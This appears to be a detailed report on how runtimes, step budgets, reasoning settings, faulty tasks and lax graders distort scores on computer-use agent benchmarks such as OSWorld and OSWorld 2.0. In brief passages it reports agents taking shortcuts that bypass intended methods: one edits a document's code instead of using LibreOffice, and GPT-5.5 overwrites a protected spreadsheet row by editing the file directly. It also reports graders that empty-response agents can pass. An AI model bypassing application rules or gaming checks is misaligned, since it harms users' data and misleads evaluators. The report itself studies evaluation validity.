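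The step budget can also reverse a ranking. Navigator n2, Yutori's own model, is slightly behind GPT-5.5 at 150 steps but almost 16 points ahead at 500. Yutori supplied those scores itself, so they deserve more caution than the official ones.

A low step limit can also hide a difference between models. Opus 4.7 and Sonnet 4.6 are 0.3 points apart at 150 steps but 7.6 points apart at 500, perhaps because the lower limit stops both before the stronger model can use its advantage.

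The right step budget depends on its purpose. A short budget makes sense for a user who needs a quick result, and a long one for a user who can leave the agent running overnight. The longer budget is better for measuring headroom because the score comes closer to what the agent can do. Even 500 steps may be too few for Opus 4.7, which gained 9 points between 300 and 500. GPT-5.5 gained nothing over the same range, so more steps alone would probably not help it.

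### One action at a time, or several

The step budget doesn't fully explain the 26-point gap at 150 steps, because GPT-5.5 could put several actions into one step, while Opus 4.7 could take only one. Clicking a field, typing a name and pressing Enter can count as one step in a runtime that allows batching, but counts as three in a runtime that doesn't.

*OSWorld 2.0* reports results for two Claude models with and without batching, all with a limit of 500 steps.

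| Model | Actions per step | Pass rate | Partial score | Steps per task | Tool calls per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | One | 18.5% | 49.3% | 191 | 191 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Several | 20.6% | 54.8% | 103 | 482 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | One | 13.9% | 49.1% | 318 | 318 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Several | 18.2% | 48.9% | 161 | 597 |

Batching roughly halved the number of steps, although both models made more tool calls in total. Their pass rates rose by 2 and 4 points. On 108 tasks, the standard error of such a difference is about 5 points, so neither gain is clear evidence that batching improves the pass rate.

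Batching would probably have a larger effect under a tight step limit. An agent that needs 161 steps on average has a much better chance of finishing within 150 than one that needs 318. Yutori's table has no batched result for Opus 4.7 at 150 steps, so it can't show how much of GPT-5.5's lead would remain with batching.

*CUA-SPEEDRUN* (Aggarwal, Jang and colleagues, 2026) studied the effect on speed by comparing 56 combinations of model, runtime and settings on 50 OSWorld tasks, using identical virtual machines. The 50 tasks were chosen to represent a set of 295 that don't depend on live internet services. For models not used to choose the tasks, scores on the 50 differed from scores on the 295 by about 2 points on average. Each of the 50 tasks is worth 2 points, so small differences in these results mean little.

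OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 91.6% with and without action batching, but batching cut its time per task from 183 seconds to 127. Letting Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 call several tools at once made it faster and raised its score by 4 points at its maximum reasoning setting, but made it slower and lowered its score by 2 points at its high setting. Batching saves time only if the model can predict what the screen will look like after the next few actions.

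A runtime can also let the model write a small program to operate the screen. *RECREATIONWORLD* (2026) tests this on tasks in which an agent explores a running application and then writes its own working copy. With the ordinary interface, the agent requests one action at a time and sees the result before choosing the next. With the programmable interface, it writes JavaScript that can click, type, repeat an action until something changes, and return only the information the agent needs.

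Claude Opus 4.8 tried to copy the same 50 Windows applications once with each interface. The quality of its copies was similar, but the average time per task fell from 4.12 hours to 3.04, and the estimated cost per task fell from $90.50 to $41.58. The model wrote 16% more text, because it had to write the programs, but read 41% less.

The time and cost figures cover only 39 of the 50 applications because they exclude pairs in which either run ended in an error or lacked full usage records. If one interface crashed more often than the other, the savings would not reflect that. Switching interfaces is still a useful example of a runtime change that matters to users but barely affects the score.

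### Screen or command line

A runtime also determines how the agent can interact with the computer. Li and colleagues found little difference on the original OSWorld between GPT-5.5 using the screen and using only commands and code. The choice can matter more on longer tasks, because some depend on how the agent makes a change as well as on the final result.

In one WeaveBench task, the agent must use the word processor LibreOffice to correct the heading styles in a document. An agent in plain Claude Code edited the document's underlying code instead. The headings looked right, but the run scored zero because the agent hadn't used the required program. The three-agent loop made the changes in LibreOffice and scored 0.89.

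Models differ in how much they use each method of operating a computer. In the runs that *OSWorld 2.0* examined, GPT-5.5 spent 78% of its effort on code, files and programming interfaces. Opus 4.7 divided its effort more evenly, with about 37% on those methods and 37% on the screen.

Both preferences led to mistakes. On a purchasing task, the models had to add approved orders to a spreadsheet while new instructions arrived by chat. GPT-5.5 edited the spreadsheet file directly and overwrote a protected row. Opus 4.7 kept the spreadsheet intact but missed one approval. A runtime with command-line tools might therefore help on tasks where only the data matters and hurt on tasks where the application enforces rules that a direct edit can bypass.

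These cases don't show how large the effect is on average. To measure that, researchers would have to run one model on OSWorld 2.0 with different sets of tools, keeping the reasoning effort and step budget fixed. The published runs with the three-agent loop changed several of these at once.

### Reasoning effort

Many models let the user choose how much reasoning they do before they act. This is a setting of the model, but the person running the evaluation has to choose it, and it can move the score as much as a new runtime. Aggarwal and colleagues varied it on 52 tasks from OSWorld 2.0 and reported these partial scores:

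| Model | Low | Medium | High | Above high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 68.2% | 67.2% | 75.0% | 76.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 35.3% | 59.9% | 60.2% | – |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 33.7% | 32.3% | 31.5% | 32.2% |
| Kimi K3 | 19.2% | – | 22.6% | 28.5% |

Gemini 3.8 Flash gained almost 25 points when the setting was raised from low to medium, but almost nothing from further increases. Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 gained nothing from any increase. The two models look about equal at the low setting, but Gemini is 28 points ahead at medium.

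The harder benchmark shows that extra reasoning can be very useful to the same Gemini model, at least up to medium, but saturation can hide this effect. On the 50 original OSWorld tasks, the model scored 91.6% at both low and medium reasoning, and 87.6% at high. A researcher who used only those tasks would conclude that extra reasoning was a waste of money.

More reasoning can save time. Raising the older Gemini 3 Flash Preview from low to medium reasoning effort increased its score on the OSWorld tasks from 33.6% to 57.6% and cut the time per task from 492 to 268 seconds. At low effort, it chose worse actions and repeated them, such as trying to enter spreadsheet text through key combinations.

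The best runtime may also depend on the reasoning setting. Aggarwal and colleagues ran GPT-5.6 Luna, a smaller OpenAI model, in Codex and in a simpler runtime that called the model directly.

| Reasoning effort | Score in Codex | Score in the simpler runtime | Time in Codex | Time in the simpler runtime |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 75.6% | 61.8% | 145 seconds | 74 seconds |
| Medium | 67.6% | 75.6% | 189 seconds | 119 seconds |
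| High | 79.6% | 81.6% | 325 seconds | 161 seconds |

Codex scored 14 points higher at low effort and 8 points lower at medium. With 50 tasks, either gap could be due to chance, as could the reversal. However, Codex was slower at every setting.

Higher pass rates at the top of OSWorld 2.0 have been expensive. GPT-5.5 passed 13.0% of the tasks at about $25 each, while Opus 4.8 passed 20.6% at about $72 each and wrote six times as much text. A ranking by score alone can therefore leave out a large difference in price. Because these are different models, the comparison doesn't show what GPT-5.5 would gain from a larger budget.

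### Screenshots and keystrokes

Even the delay between an action and the next screenshot can affect an agent. Ordinary runtimes take two or three seconds to return the screenshot, mostly because they deliberately pause. Aggarwal and colleagues built one that returns it within 28 milliseconds.

The researchers thought that taking screenshots sooner might save time, but it made GPT-6 Astra slower. Its average time at low effort rose from 89.5 to 99.0 seconds per task, while its score hardly changed. Without the old pause, screenshots arrived before the applications had finished responding. In one run, the agent opened a "Save As" window, received a screenshot in which the window hadn't yet appeared, and had to ask for another almost six seconds later. A model trained with faster screenshots might learn to wait a fraction of a second, but current models often wait too long.

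Other problems come from ordinary software bugs. Aggarwal and colleagues sent 94 kinds of mouse and keyboard input to a test program through widely used control software, and 11 failed. A request to type "<" produced ">", and accented letters disappeared.

Some runtimes also changed correct instructions from the model. One built for Gemini turned a request to scroll down into a long scroll upwards. One built for Qwen 3.5 carried out the first action in a reply and silently ignored the rest. After the researchers corrected the faults in their own system, all 94 inputs worked in every test.

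It is unclear how many points agents lose to such faults on a typical benchmark. An agent might notice a wrong character and correct it, or it might fail the task. In either case, the score would understate the model's ability, and studying the model's decisions alone would not reveal why.

### Settings to check before comparing two scores

The same model can have very different published scores on the same benchmark. Yutori lists a partial score of 58.3% for Kimi K3 on OSWorld 2.0 at maximum reasoning effort, while Aggarwal and colleagues obtained 28.5% at the same effort. They used only 52 of the 108 tasks, which may explain part of the gap. But GPT-6 Astra scored 72.6% on Yutori's list and 76.9% in their tests, so the smaller set can't be much harder for every model. Differences in the runtime or its limits are a likely reason for the rest of the gap.

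Before treating a gap between two scores as a difference between models, a reader should find out:

- which version of the model and which reasoning setting each tester used
- which runtime ran the model, including any extra layer that plans or checks the work
- how many steps and how much time the agent had, and whether one step could contain several actions
- whether the agent had a command line, administrator rights or added tools
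- whether both agents attempted the same tasks, and how many times
- which program or model graded the work, and what score counted as a pass
- how much each run cost

Leaderboards often omit some of these runtime details. In Yutori's table of 500-step results, updated on 3 September 2026, none of the five highest entries shows whether the agent could batch its actions. The table also lists Qwen 3.7-Plus with its reasoning mode on, although *OSWorld 2.0* reports that it was off.

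Claude Fable 5.1 leads that table with 77.9%, ahead of GPT-6 Astra at 72.6%. This 5.3-point gap is slightly smaller than the 5.5-point gap between Opus 4.8 with and without batching.

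## The true ceiling: faulty tasks, faulty graders and the human baseline

A better runtime or a longer step budget can raise the best score on a benchmark, but the remaining headroom also depends on the ceiling, which impossible tasks and overly strict graders can lower to well below 100%.

### How grading errors change a score

Suppose an agent truly completes a share p of the tasks. The grader wrongly rejects a share b of the correct runs and wrongly accepts a share g of the failed ones. The benchmark then reports:

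observed score = p(1 − b) + (1 − p)g

The first term covers correct runs that the grader accepts, and the second covers failed runs that it wrongly accepts. For a faultless agent, p is 1, so the second term is zero and the ceiling is 1 − b. Impossible tasks also count towards b, since even a faultless agent scores zero on them.

If a benchmark has b = 10% and a best score of 88%, the ceiling is 90%, so only 2 points of headroom remain rather than 12. If the grader never accepts a failed run, the best agent completes 0.88 ÷ 0.90, or about 98%, of the tasks that can be passed. Setting g to 5% gives almost the same answer, because the grader has so few failed runs to accept.

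At that level, most of the recorded failures are the benchmark's fault. The table keeps b at 10% and g at zero.

| Tasks truly completed | Observed score | Share of recorded failures that are wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 45% | 9% |
| 80% | 72% | 29% |
| 95% | 85.5% | 66% |
| 100% | 90% | 100% |

Someone checking a weak agent's failures would find this grader fairly reliable, but someone checking a strong agent's would find the same grader wrong most of the time.

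False passes matter more when scores are low, because there are more failed runs to pass by mistake. On WeaveBench, the judge that saw only the finished files passed 53.5% of GPT-5.5's runs, and the judge that audited the whole run passed 33.3%. If the audit is right and the first judge rejected no good work, the first judge wrongly passed 23 of the 76 failed runs, a false-pass rate of about 30%. If five of those 23 runs were actually good, GPT-5.5 completed 37.7% of the tasks and the false-pass rate was about 25%.

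The audit might also be too lenient. *OSReward* (2026) compares AI judges with the human-written graders of existing benchmarks. It finds the worst agreement on desktop tasks, where the judges accept failed runs, especially long ones. WeaveBench's runs are long, but Li and colleagues told their judge to search for nine known kinds of shortcut, which should make it stricter than most.

Lax grading also shrinks the measured differences between agents. If b and g are the same for two agents, the gap between their observed scores is the true gap multiplied by (1 − b − g). With g at 30% and b at zero, a true gap of 10 points shrinks to 7. If the agents complete about half the tasks, researchers would need nearly twice as many tasks to detect the smaller gap.

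*The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (Rosset, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) found a larger distortion on WebVoyager, a benchmark of tasks on live websites. The benchmark's own grader passed 74.6% of runs by Fara-7B, a small Microsoft model, and 90.6% of runs by GPT-5. The researchers' stricter grader passed 37.9% and 71.0%, respectively. This widened the gap between the models from 16 percentage points to 33 and increased GPT-5's remaining headroom from 9 points to 29.

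The stricter grader also makes mistakes. On two sets of human-labelled runs, it accepted only 1% and 8% of the failures but rejected about three in ten of the successes, so 71.0% may be too low. The human labels weren't perfect either. When annotators read the grader's reasoning, they changed about 17% of their verdicts, nearly always from pass to fail.

### What Epoch AI found in OSWorld

OSWorld's graders are scripts, which avoid an AI judge's weaknesses, but their writers had to anticipate every acceptable result. For Epoch AI's review, one author inspected all 361 commonly used tasks and another checked a random sample. They concluded that about 10% of the tasks had errors serious enough to invalidate them.

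Some checks are too strict. One task asks for rental cars at Boston's airport "from the 10th to the 11th of next month", but the grader also requires a time of noon on both days, which the user never mentioned. Other checks are too lax. In one task, a user complains that a spreadsheet's cells are too big and asks the agent to zoom out a little from 260%. The grader checks only that the zoom level fell, so an agent that shrank the sheet to an unreadable 10% would pass. A few tasks have the wrong expected answer. For one of them, Epoch AI calculated a median price of 25.27, but the answer file has 24.93.

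Because these errors work in both directions, we can't use the 10% in place of b. An agent might also pass the car rental task by choosing noon by chance. If every faulty task rejected every answer, the ceiling would be 90%. *Desktop-Delta Bench* (2026) reports that leading agents had exceeded 85% on OSWorld-Verified by July 2026, so they would have had less than 5 points of headroom below that ceiling, compared with less than 15 below 100%.

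Faulty tasks can put a benchmark's ceiling well below 100%. OpenAI estimates in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* that about 30% of the tasks in SWE-Bench Pro, a coding benchmark, are broken. If correct solutions failed all of them, a perfect programmer would score about 70%.

OSWorld's ceiling can also change without anyone editing the benchmark. About 10% of its tasks rely on live websites. In one, the agent must find the cheapest New York hotel for two adults next weekend, and the grader checks for elements at exact positions in the code of a TripAdvisor page. If TripAdvisor rearranges the page, no agent can pass the task.

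Many more tasks are possible but have unclear instructions. In one, the agent must align the first text box on a slide to the right. That could mean moving the box or moving the text inside it, and on some slides the "first textbox" is part of a group. One of Epoch AI's reviewers found this fatally ambiguous, while the other thought the best guess was reasonable, and that guess matched the answer file.

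People passed 72% of tasks, so ambiguity can have caused them to fail at most 28%. Epoch AI suggests that ambiguity affects at most 28% of all tasks, but the true share could be higher because people can pass an ambiguous task by guessing the intended meaning.

### A right grade on the wrong kind of task

A correct grade can still be weak evidence of the skill a reader has in mind. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes two kinds of validity. A benchmark has outcome validity if a pass means the agent completed the task, and task validity if an agent can complete the task only by having the skill the benchmark is meant to test.

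The rental car check lacks outcome validity. OSWorld's terminal tasks raise the other problem, at least for readers who want to know how well an agent uses a screen. In one task, a user asks how to force a frozen word processor to quit from the command line. In another, a user wants to install an extension in the code editor VS Code, which takes either a few clicks or one typed command. An agent that types the right command deserves to pass, but its pass isn't evidence that it can use a graphical interface.

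Such tasks don't lower the ceiling, and neither do the ones where a script can replace much of the clicking, so it would be a mistake to add Epoch AI's 15% and 30% for these two groups to the 10% of faulty tasks. Whether they are flaws depends on the question being asked, since a script is fine for someone who wants the blank cells of a spreadsheet filled in.

Poor task validity can also give points to an agent with no skill. Zhu and colleagues describe an agent that returns only empty responses on τ-bench, a customer-service benchmark. It passes 38% of the airline tasks because many of those tasks involve a request that the airline's rules forbid, and for those the grader checks only that the agent changed nothing.

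OSWorld has a smaller version of this problem. An agent that always answered FAIL would score 8.1%, because that is the right answer on 30 of the tasks. GPT-4V working from screenshots scored 5.3% in the original experiments by Xie and colleagues. Today's leading scores are far above 8.1%, but very low scores on the early leaderboard are hard to interpret for this reason.

### Repairing more than 300 faults

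XLANG Lab spent over 400 hours checking OSWorld before its release in April 2024. During the next 15 months, companies and research groups still reported about 300 problems. A team of about ten people then worked for roughly two months to fix them, and released the result in July 2025 as OSWorld-Verified.

Many of the faults arose because websites changed their layout or began to block automated visitors. Others came from the setup. One task asks the agent to paste a screenshot at the user's cursor, which the setup script positions by pressing the down key eight times. If the word processor hadn't finished loading by then, the task started in the wrong state.

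The task writers had also missed some valid solutions. They had marked a request to customise VS Code's background as impossible, but an agent could do it by installing an extension. An agent that did this would have received a failing score.

XLANG Lab says it mostly repaired the graders and changed instructions only when it had to, so that new scores would stay close to old ones. The revised graders accept several answers where an instruction allows them and ignore small differences in colour or formatting. Epoch AI describes a more extensive revision that updated most of the instructions as well as the graders.

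Either way, the repairs made scores from before and after July 2025 hard to compare. If they cut b from 15% to 5%, the score of an agent that truly completes 60% of tasks would rise from 51% to 57% without the agent improving. The reports may also have been one-sided, since a company has more reason to complain when its agent is wrongly marked as failing a task than when it is wrongly marked as passing.

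XLANG Lab asked people to compare results from the new version only with each other. But it put the new version in the same place as the old one, and people kept calling both OSWorld. The maintainers have since changed about another 10% of the instructions. The repairs were worth making because without them the benchmark would have kept failing agents for correct work, but a score without a version date is now hard to use.

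### How often a fail verdict is wrong

Dong and colleagues measured grading errors by auditing runs instead of reading the tasks. They took 150 runs that five benchmarks had recorded as failures, 57 from OSWorld-Verified and 93 from four web benchmarks. GPT-5.5 and a Claude Sonnet model each reviewed the full record of every run without seeing the other's verdict. Two groups of people then independently reviewed 104 of the runs, including all those the models disagreed on, and a majority vote settled any remaining differences.

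| Benchmark | Failures audited | Grader rejected good work | Broken task | Wrong verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OSWorld-Verified | 57 | 8 | 2 | 17.5% |
| WebArena | 23 | 5 | 0 | 21.7% |
| VisualWebArena | 23 | 3 | 0 | 13.0% |
| WorkArena | 24 | 0 | 0 | 0% |
| AssistantBench | 23 | 0 | 5 | 21.7% |
| All | 150 | 16 | 7 | 15.3% |

In one OSWorld task, the agent must report the battery percentage of a virtual machine that has no battery. On AssistantBench, where agents look up answers on the open web, some runs ended at search engines that were down or blocked by a human-verification check.

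These rates are rough, with a 95% interval of 10% to 22% for the overall figure and wider intervals for single benchmarks. The reviewers also disagreed a good deal. On the 104 runs that all of them reviewed, one model judged 7.7% of the verdicts wrong and one group of people judged 20.2% wrong, although this set deliberately included the hardest cases.

The 17.5% for OSWorld-Verified is a share of failures, while b is a share of correct runs. For an agent that scored 60%, 17.5% of failures being wrong would mean 7 wrongly failed tasks in every 100. If every recorded pass was right, the agent would actually have completed 67, so b would be about 10%. At a score of 85%, the same 17.5% would give a b of only 3%, but the share of failures that are wrong is unlikely to stay the same as agents improve, for the reason shown in the first table.

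Dong and colleagues sampled only failures, so their audit shows that OSWorld's scripts reject some good work, but not how often they accept bad work. It therefore can't show whether the scripts understate or overstate agents' ability overall. Cui, Huang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Agentic Reward Modeling* that hand-written checkers such as OSWorld's are inaccurate on open-ended tasks and on tasks with several valid solutions. Epoch AI's zoom example shows how a false pass could arise, though the lax check would cause one only if an agent zoomed out to 10%.

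### Whether errors change the ranking

If a grader makes errors at the same rates for every agent, the scores change but the ranking doesn't, as long as b and g add up to less than 100%. Rankings can change when the grader makes more errors on some agents than on others. Dong and colleagues warn that faulty verdicts can put systems in the wrong order, but they didn't recalculate any rankings.

*Silent Instrument Errors Reorder Agent Leaderboards* (Liu, 2026) did so for two leaderboards outside desktop work. One of them, the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, ran the same nine models on airline customer-service tasks in two runtimes, one written for the benchmark and one general-purpose. The benchmark-specific runtime scored 13 points higher, which suggested that a general design reduces accuracy.

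The real cause was how conversations ended. The benchmark grades a conversation only after the agent calls a particular tool or the simulated customer sends a stop signal. The general-purpose runtime often sent a closing message and quit before either had happened. Only 51% of its conversations were graded, compared with 98% for the other runtime, and the leaderboard recorded the rest as failures. When Liu graded them under the benchmark's own rule, the general-purpose runtime's pass rate rose from 30% to 43% and the gap disappeared. In the formula, b had been about 30% for the general-purpose runtime and close to zero for the other.

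Part of that correction is generous, because most of the gain came from tasks where the agent only had to leave the airline's database unchanged. On tasks that required a change, the pass rate rose from 28% to 33%. Regrading also reversed the order of 48 of the 351 pairs of runs, but only one of the nine models changed which of the two runtimes it did better in.

Repairs can also reorder a leaderboard. On τ²-bench, a successor to the airline benchmark, an announced correction to the grader moved Gemini 3 Flash from ninth place to a tie for fifth. In another case, software for regrading old runs misread four files and rebuilt the test without the simulated customer's tools. Scores fell by 59 to 82 points, and the program still reported them as ordinary results.

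Something similar could happen on a desktop benchmark, where a grader may check for the traces that clicking leaves. An agent that uses scripts could then have a higher b than one that uses the mouse, even if both finish the same tasks. How often this changes the ranking of desktop agents is unknown.

### What the human baseline measures

People passed 72.36% of the tasks in the original OSWorld study, and writers often treat this figure as the score agents need to reach. The participants were computer science students with basic software skills who had not seen the tasks or used the programs before. Their score corresponds to 267 of 369 tasks, with a standard error of about 2.3 points.

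Xie and colleagues took the 102 failures as a sign that the tasks were demanding, but they did not analyse what went wrong. Epoch AI assumes the failures came from a mixture of unclear instructions, invalid tasks and testers who weren't motivated enough to persist. Unfamiliar software must have slowed the students down, since a significant number of tasks took them 15 minutes or more, but it probably wasn't the main reason they failed. They passed 73.5% of tasks in VS Code and the image editor GIMP, and 70.5% in the web browser, media player and email program. The difference could be chance, but a beginner should find GIMP much harder than a browser.

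Faulty tasks limit people as well as agents. If 10% of the original tasks had been impossible to pass, the students would have passed about 80% of the rest. The human baseline also predates the repairs. When XLANG Lab released OSWorld-Verified, it divided the best agent's new score of 60.76% by the old human score and concluded that agents had reached 84.4% of human capability. The repairs would presumably have raised human scores too, so the comparison overstated how well agents performed relative to people.

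An agent that scores above the human baseline of 72.36% has not saturated the benchmark, because the ceiling is higher. Agents that score 75% and 85% are both above the baseline, but on 361 tasks the gap between them is still more than three standard errors.

Such an agent is not superhuman either. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) proposes drawing a human baseline from a large, demographically representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education, who work under the same conditions as the AI. The OSWorld students were probably more comfortable with computers than that group, but much less skilled than people who edit images or spreadsheets for a living. Beating the students shows that an agent passes more short tasks than a capable beginner does.

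Agents do much worse on longer tasks. In June 2026, the best agent was already above the human baseline on the original benchmark, but the best pairing passed only 20.6% of the tasks in *OSWorld 2.0*. The agents rarely struggled with basic clicking or coding, but they lost track of constraints, missed information that arrived partway through, guessed when they should have asked the user, and skipped checks. A task that takes a person two minutes gives an agent few chances to make those mistakes.

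## How fast computer-use benchmarks fill up

The best published score on OSWorld rose from 12.24% in April 2024 to 90.2% in July 2026. Agents improved a great deal, but better models explain only part of the rise, because the two scores come from different versions of the benchmark and very different runtimes.

### OSWorld from 12% to 90%

Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* (2026) copies the official results for the revised benchmark from its release in July 2025 to early August 2026. The table starts with the best score from the original paper, followed by the main records from that list.

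| Date | Agent | Pass rate | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2024 | Best model in the original paper | 12.24% | Original tasks, 15 steps |
| 28 July 2025 | o3 in GTA1 | 53.1% | Revised tasks, 100 steps, could run code |
| 4 August 2025 | CoACT-1 | 60.8% | 150 steps, could run code |
| 4 October 2025 | GPT-5 in Agent S3 | 69.9% | Ten attempts per task, could run code |
| 11 December 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5 in Agent S3 | 72.6% | Ten attempts per task, could run code |
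| 25 February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.5 in HIPPO Agent | 74.5% | One attempt, could run code |
| 20 April 2026 | Holo3, a specialised model | 80.4% | One attempt, screen only |
| 21 May 2026 | Claude Opus 4.7 in Pointer Agent | 83.6% | One attempt, could run code |
| 25 July 2026 | Intelligence-Indeed Agent | 90.2% | One attempt, could run code |

Between the first two rows, XLANG Lab repaired the tasks and graders, and testers began to allow many more steps. Many of the later records were also set with agent frameworks, which are runtimes that add planning, extra tools or other models to a main model. On the day the revised benchmark came out, OpenAI's o3 passed 23.0% of tasks on its own and 53.1% in the GTA1 framework.

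Frameworks kept improving even when the model stayed the same. With one attempt per task, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 66.0% in Agent S3 in December 2025, 74.5% in HIPPO Agent in February 2026 and 76.3% in VLAA-GUI in April, a gain of 10 points in about four months.

The best evidence of progress in the models themselves comes from the entries on the list in which a single model works only through the screen, with one attempt per task. The top score among these entries rose from 43.9% in July 2025 (Claude Sonnet 4) to 62.9% in October (Claude Sonnet 4.5), 72.1% in March 2026 (Claude Sonnet 4.6), 80.4% in April (Holo3) and 86.0% in August (Claude Fable 5). Even these scores are not fully comparable, because the first came from a 50-step run and the others from 100-step runs, and XLANG Lab kept editing instructions during the year.

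Some well-known scores come from developers and don't appear on the official list. One is the 83.5% that *OSWorld 2.0* reports for Claude Opus 4.8. R&D World (2026), which collected developers' figures in June, lists 83.4% for the same model and 85.0% for Fable 5. The official score for Fable 5 is a point higher, so Anthropic's own testing doesn't seem to have overstated the model's performance.

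### When agents passed the human baseline

People passed 72.36% of tasks in the original study. When agents overtook them depends on whether a system that makes several attempts at each task counts as an agent. Agent S3 reached 72.6% in December 2025, but it tried every task ten times and then selected one of the attempts. In February 2026, HIPPO Agent became the first on the official list to pass the human score with a single attempt.

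In March, OpenAI reported 75% for GPT-5.4, which Future Humanism (2026) describes as the first general-purpose model to score above the human level. On the official list, no model working only through the screen exceeded that level until April.

The December result was only 0.2 points above a human score that has a standard error of 2.3 points and was measured before the repairs. A safer conclusion is that agents matched the students during the winter and were clearly ahead by the summer.

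By August, the leading scores had moved close together. The top five on the full list were 90.2%, 86.0%, 83.6%, 83.4% and 82.8%. On 361 tasks, first place is 2.9 standard errors above fifth, but second place is only 1.2 above fifth. Akhtar and colleagues' index is 0.64 for these scores, within their "moderate" band. Faulty tasks may keep the highest achievable score well below 100%, so the leader could have only a few points left to gain.

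Developers have started to replace OSWorld-Verified, which they were still using in June to compare their best models. In September, OpenAI's launch results for GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 both used OSWorld 2.0 instead.

### What the makers changed in OSWorld 2.0

XLANG Lab released OSWorld 2.0 in June 2026 because it thought high scores on the old tasks overstated what agents could do. The old tasks seldom depended on anything outside the instruction. The 108 new tasks take a skilled person a median of 1.6 hours, about 48 times the old median, and nearly 70% take more than an hour.

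In one of them, the user asks for help with a reimbursement claim. The agent has to:

1. follow a PDF tutorial for an old-fashioned expenses website
2. find the right amount in a set of messy receipts
3. trace the order through the user's email and bank account
4. recover missing employee details from an earlier report
5. notice a new email that arrives during the work and changes what the claim should contain
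6. ask the user about an inconsistency that the records can't settle
7. collect the supporting documents, review the claim and submit it

The fifth step tests whether an agent keeps checking for new information. In OSWorld 2.0, the agent can receive emails or chat messages partway through a task, whereas in the original OSWorld nothing relevant changed unless the agent changed it.

For the sixth step, the benchmark includes a simulated user, a program that answers the agent's questions from a fixed set of facts about the task that the agent would otherwise have to guess.

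The makers also built their own versions of 31 websites, including email, banking and team chat, to avoid the faults that live websites had caused in the original benchmark. A grader can read the records of these copies directly.

Graders apply all of a task's checkpoints, about 27 on average, to the final state. Programs check most of them. AI judges supply 11.5% of the total score and at most half the score on any one task.

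Before release, two people independently completed each task, and several leading agents attempted it. The researchers looked for graders that would reject good work or accept bad work. For example, if a task required the shortest walking route and the grader checked only the places along the way, an agent could pass with a driving route.

### The first results

At release, the best pairing passed 20.6% of tasks and had a partial score of 54.8%. A pass requires every checkpoint. If every task had 27 checkpoints and an agent had the same independent chance of meeting each one, it would need a 94% chance per checkpoint to pass 20.6% of tasks, and its partial score would also be 94%. The real partial score was far lower, so the missed checkpoints must have been concentrated in certain tasks, where the agent left much of the work undone while finishing others.

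Pass rates fell almost to zero on the longest workflows, although partial scores there stayed high. Agents also struggled with some tasks that people find easy, so length doesn't explain every failure.

*OSWorld 2.0* attributes the agents' lost constraints, missed messages and skipped checks mainly to poor tracking of the overall task. The agents spent less than 7% of their effort on finding and fixing their own mistakes. They did worst when they had to work out something not shown on any screen, keep track of many items, or reconcile conflicting records.

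The gains from a separate manager and auditor on WeaveBench suggest that these weaknesses are partly in the runtime. But the researchers expect more progress from agents that remember the task, respond to changes and correct themselves than from longer step budgets or larger models.

### Scores since June

Headlines about OSWorld 2.0 soon reported partial scores above 70%. The right starting point for these scores is 54.8%. Comparing them with 20.6% wrongly suggests that the best result more than tripled within months.

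Steel, a company that tracks results for AI agents, lists both measures where it can find them. The table gives the most informative entries as of 27 November 2026. A dash means Steel lists no pass rate.

| System | Pass rate | Partial score | Who ran it, and on which tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 20.6% | 54.8% | Benchmark's makers, at release |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 27.3% | 62.7% | Snorkel AI, a co-author of the benchmark |
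| Simular Sai | 28.3% | 73.0% | Simular, also a co-author |
| Claude Opus 5 | 31.4% | 68.3% | Snorkel AI |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 32.0% | 66.9% | Meta, August version |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 41.7% | 77.9% | Anthropic, modified tasks and grading |
| GPT-6 Astra | – | 72.6% | OpenAI, offline subset of the August version |
| Gemini 4 Argon | – | 69.2% | Google, best of three runs on the same subset |

Excluding the modified run, the best pass rate rose from 20.6% to 32.0%, and the best partial score from 54.8% to 73.0%. With 108 tasks, the 11-point gain in pass rate is about 1.9 standard errors when calculated from the totals. Several later systems also score well above 20.6%, so the improvement is probably real, but its size is uncertain.

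Fable 5.1's jump to 41.7% is much larger, but it isn't directly comparable because Anthropic changed both the tasks and the grading for that run. Scores for an older model, Claude Opus 5, give a rough idea of how much the changes raised results. Opus 5 passed 39.6% of tasks according to Anthropic's comparison table, as reproduced on the website Tabbit, but 31.4% in Snorkel AI's run on the ordinary benchmark. Its partial score was 75.4% in the table, compared with 70.6% in Anthropic's earlier results. If the changes raised Fable 5.1's scores by the same amounts, it would pass about a third of the ordinary tasks and have a partial score of about 73%, close to the other leaders. This estimate is rough because the benchmark's makers revised it in August, and the runs may not have used the same version.

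OpenAI's score needs a smaller correction, if any. OpenAI left out the tasks that require internet access. Opus 5 scored 70.2% on this offline subset, almost the same as Anthropic's 70.6% on the full benchmark, while GPT-5.6 Sol scored about 3 points higher on the subset than on the full benchmark.

The choice of measure can also change the ranking. Simular's Sai has a higher partial score than Opus 5 but a lower pass rate, meaning it made more progress on average but finished fewer tasks. Steel ranks systems by partial score because that separates them better, while Epoch AI charts the pass rate. Simular says Sai costs $15.70 per task, about a fifth of what the best pairing cost in June.

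Yutori found that nobody had updated the official leaderboard between 25 June and early September, so most later results come from companies testing their own products. Steel's list has no score of either kind for GPT-6.2 Astra or Claude Fable 5.2. The 32.0% is therefore the best comparable pass rate on record, but the newest models may well do better.

OSWorld 2.0 can also separate models that score almost the same on its predecessor, OSWorld-Verified. Opus 4.8 scores 83.5% on OSWorld-Verified and Opus 5 scores 83.4%. On OSWorld 2.0, Anthropic reported partial scores of 55.7% for Opus 4.8 and 70.6% for Opus 5.

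### MyPCBench and a crowded middle

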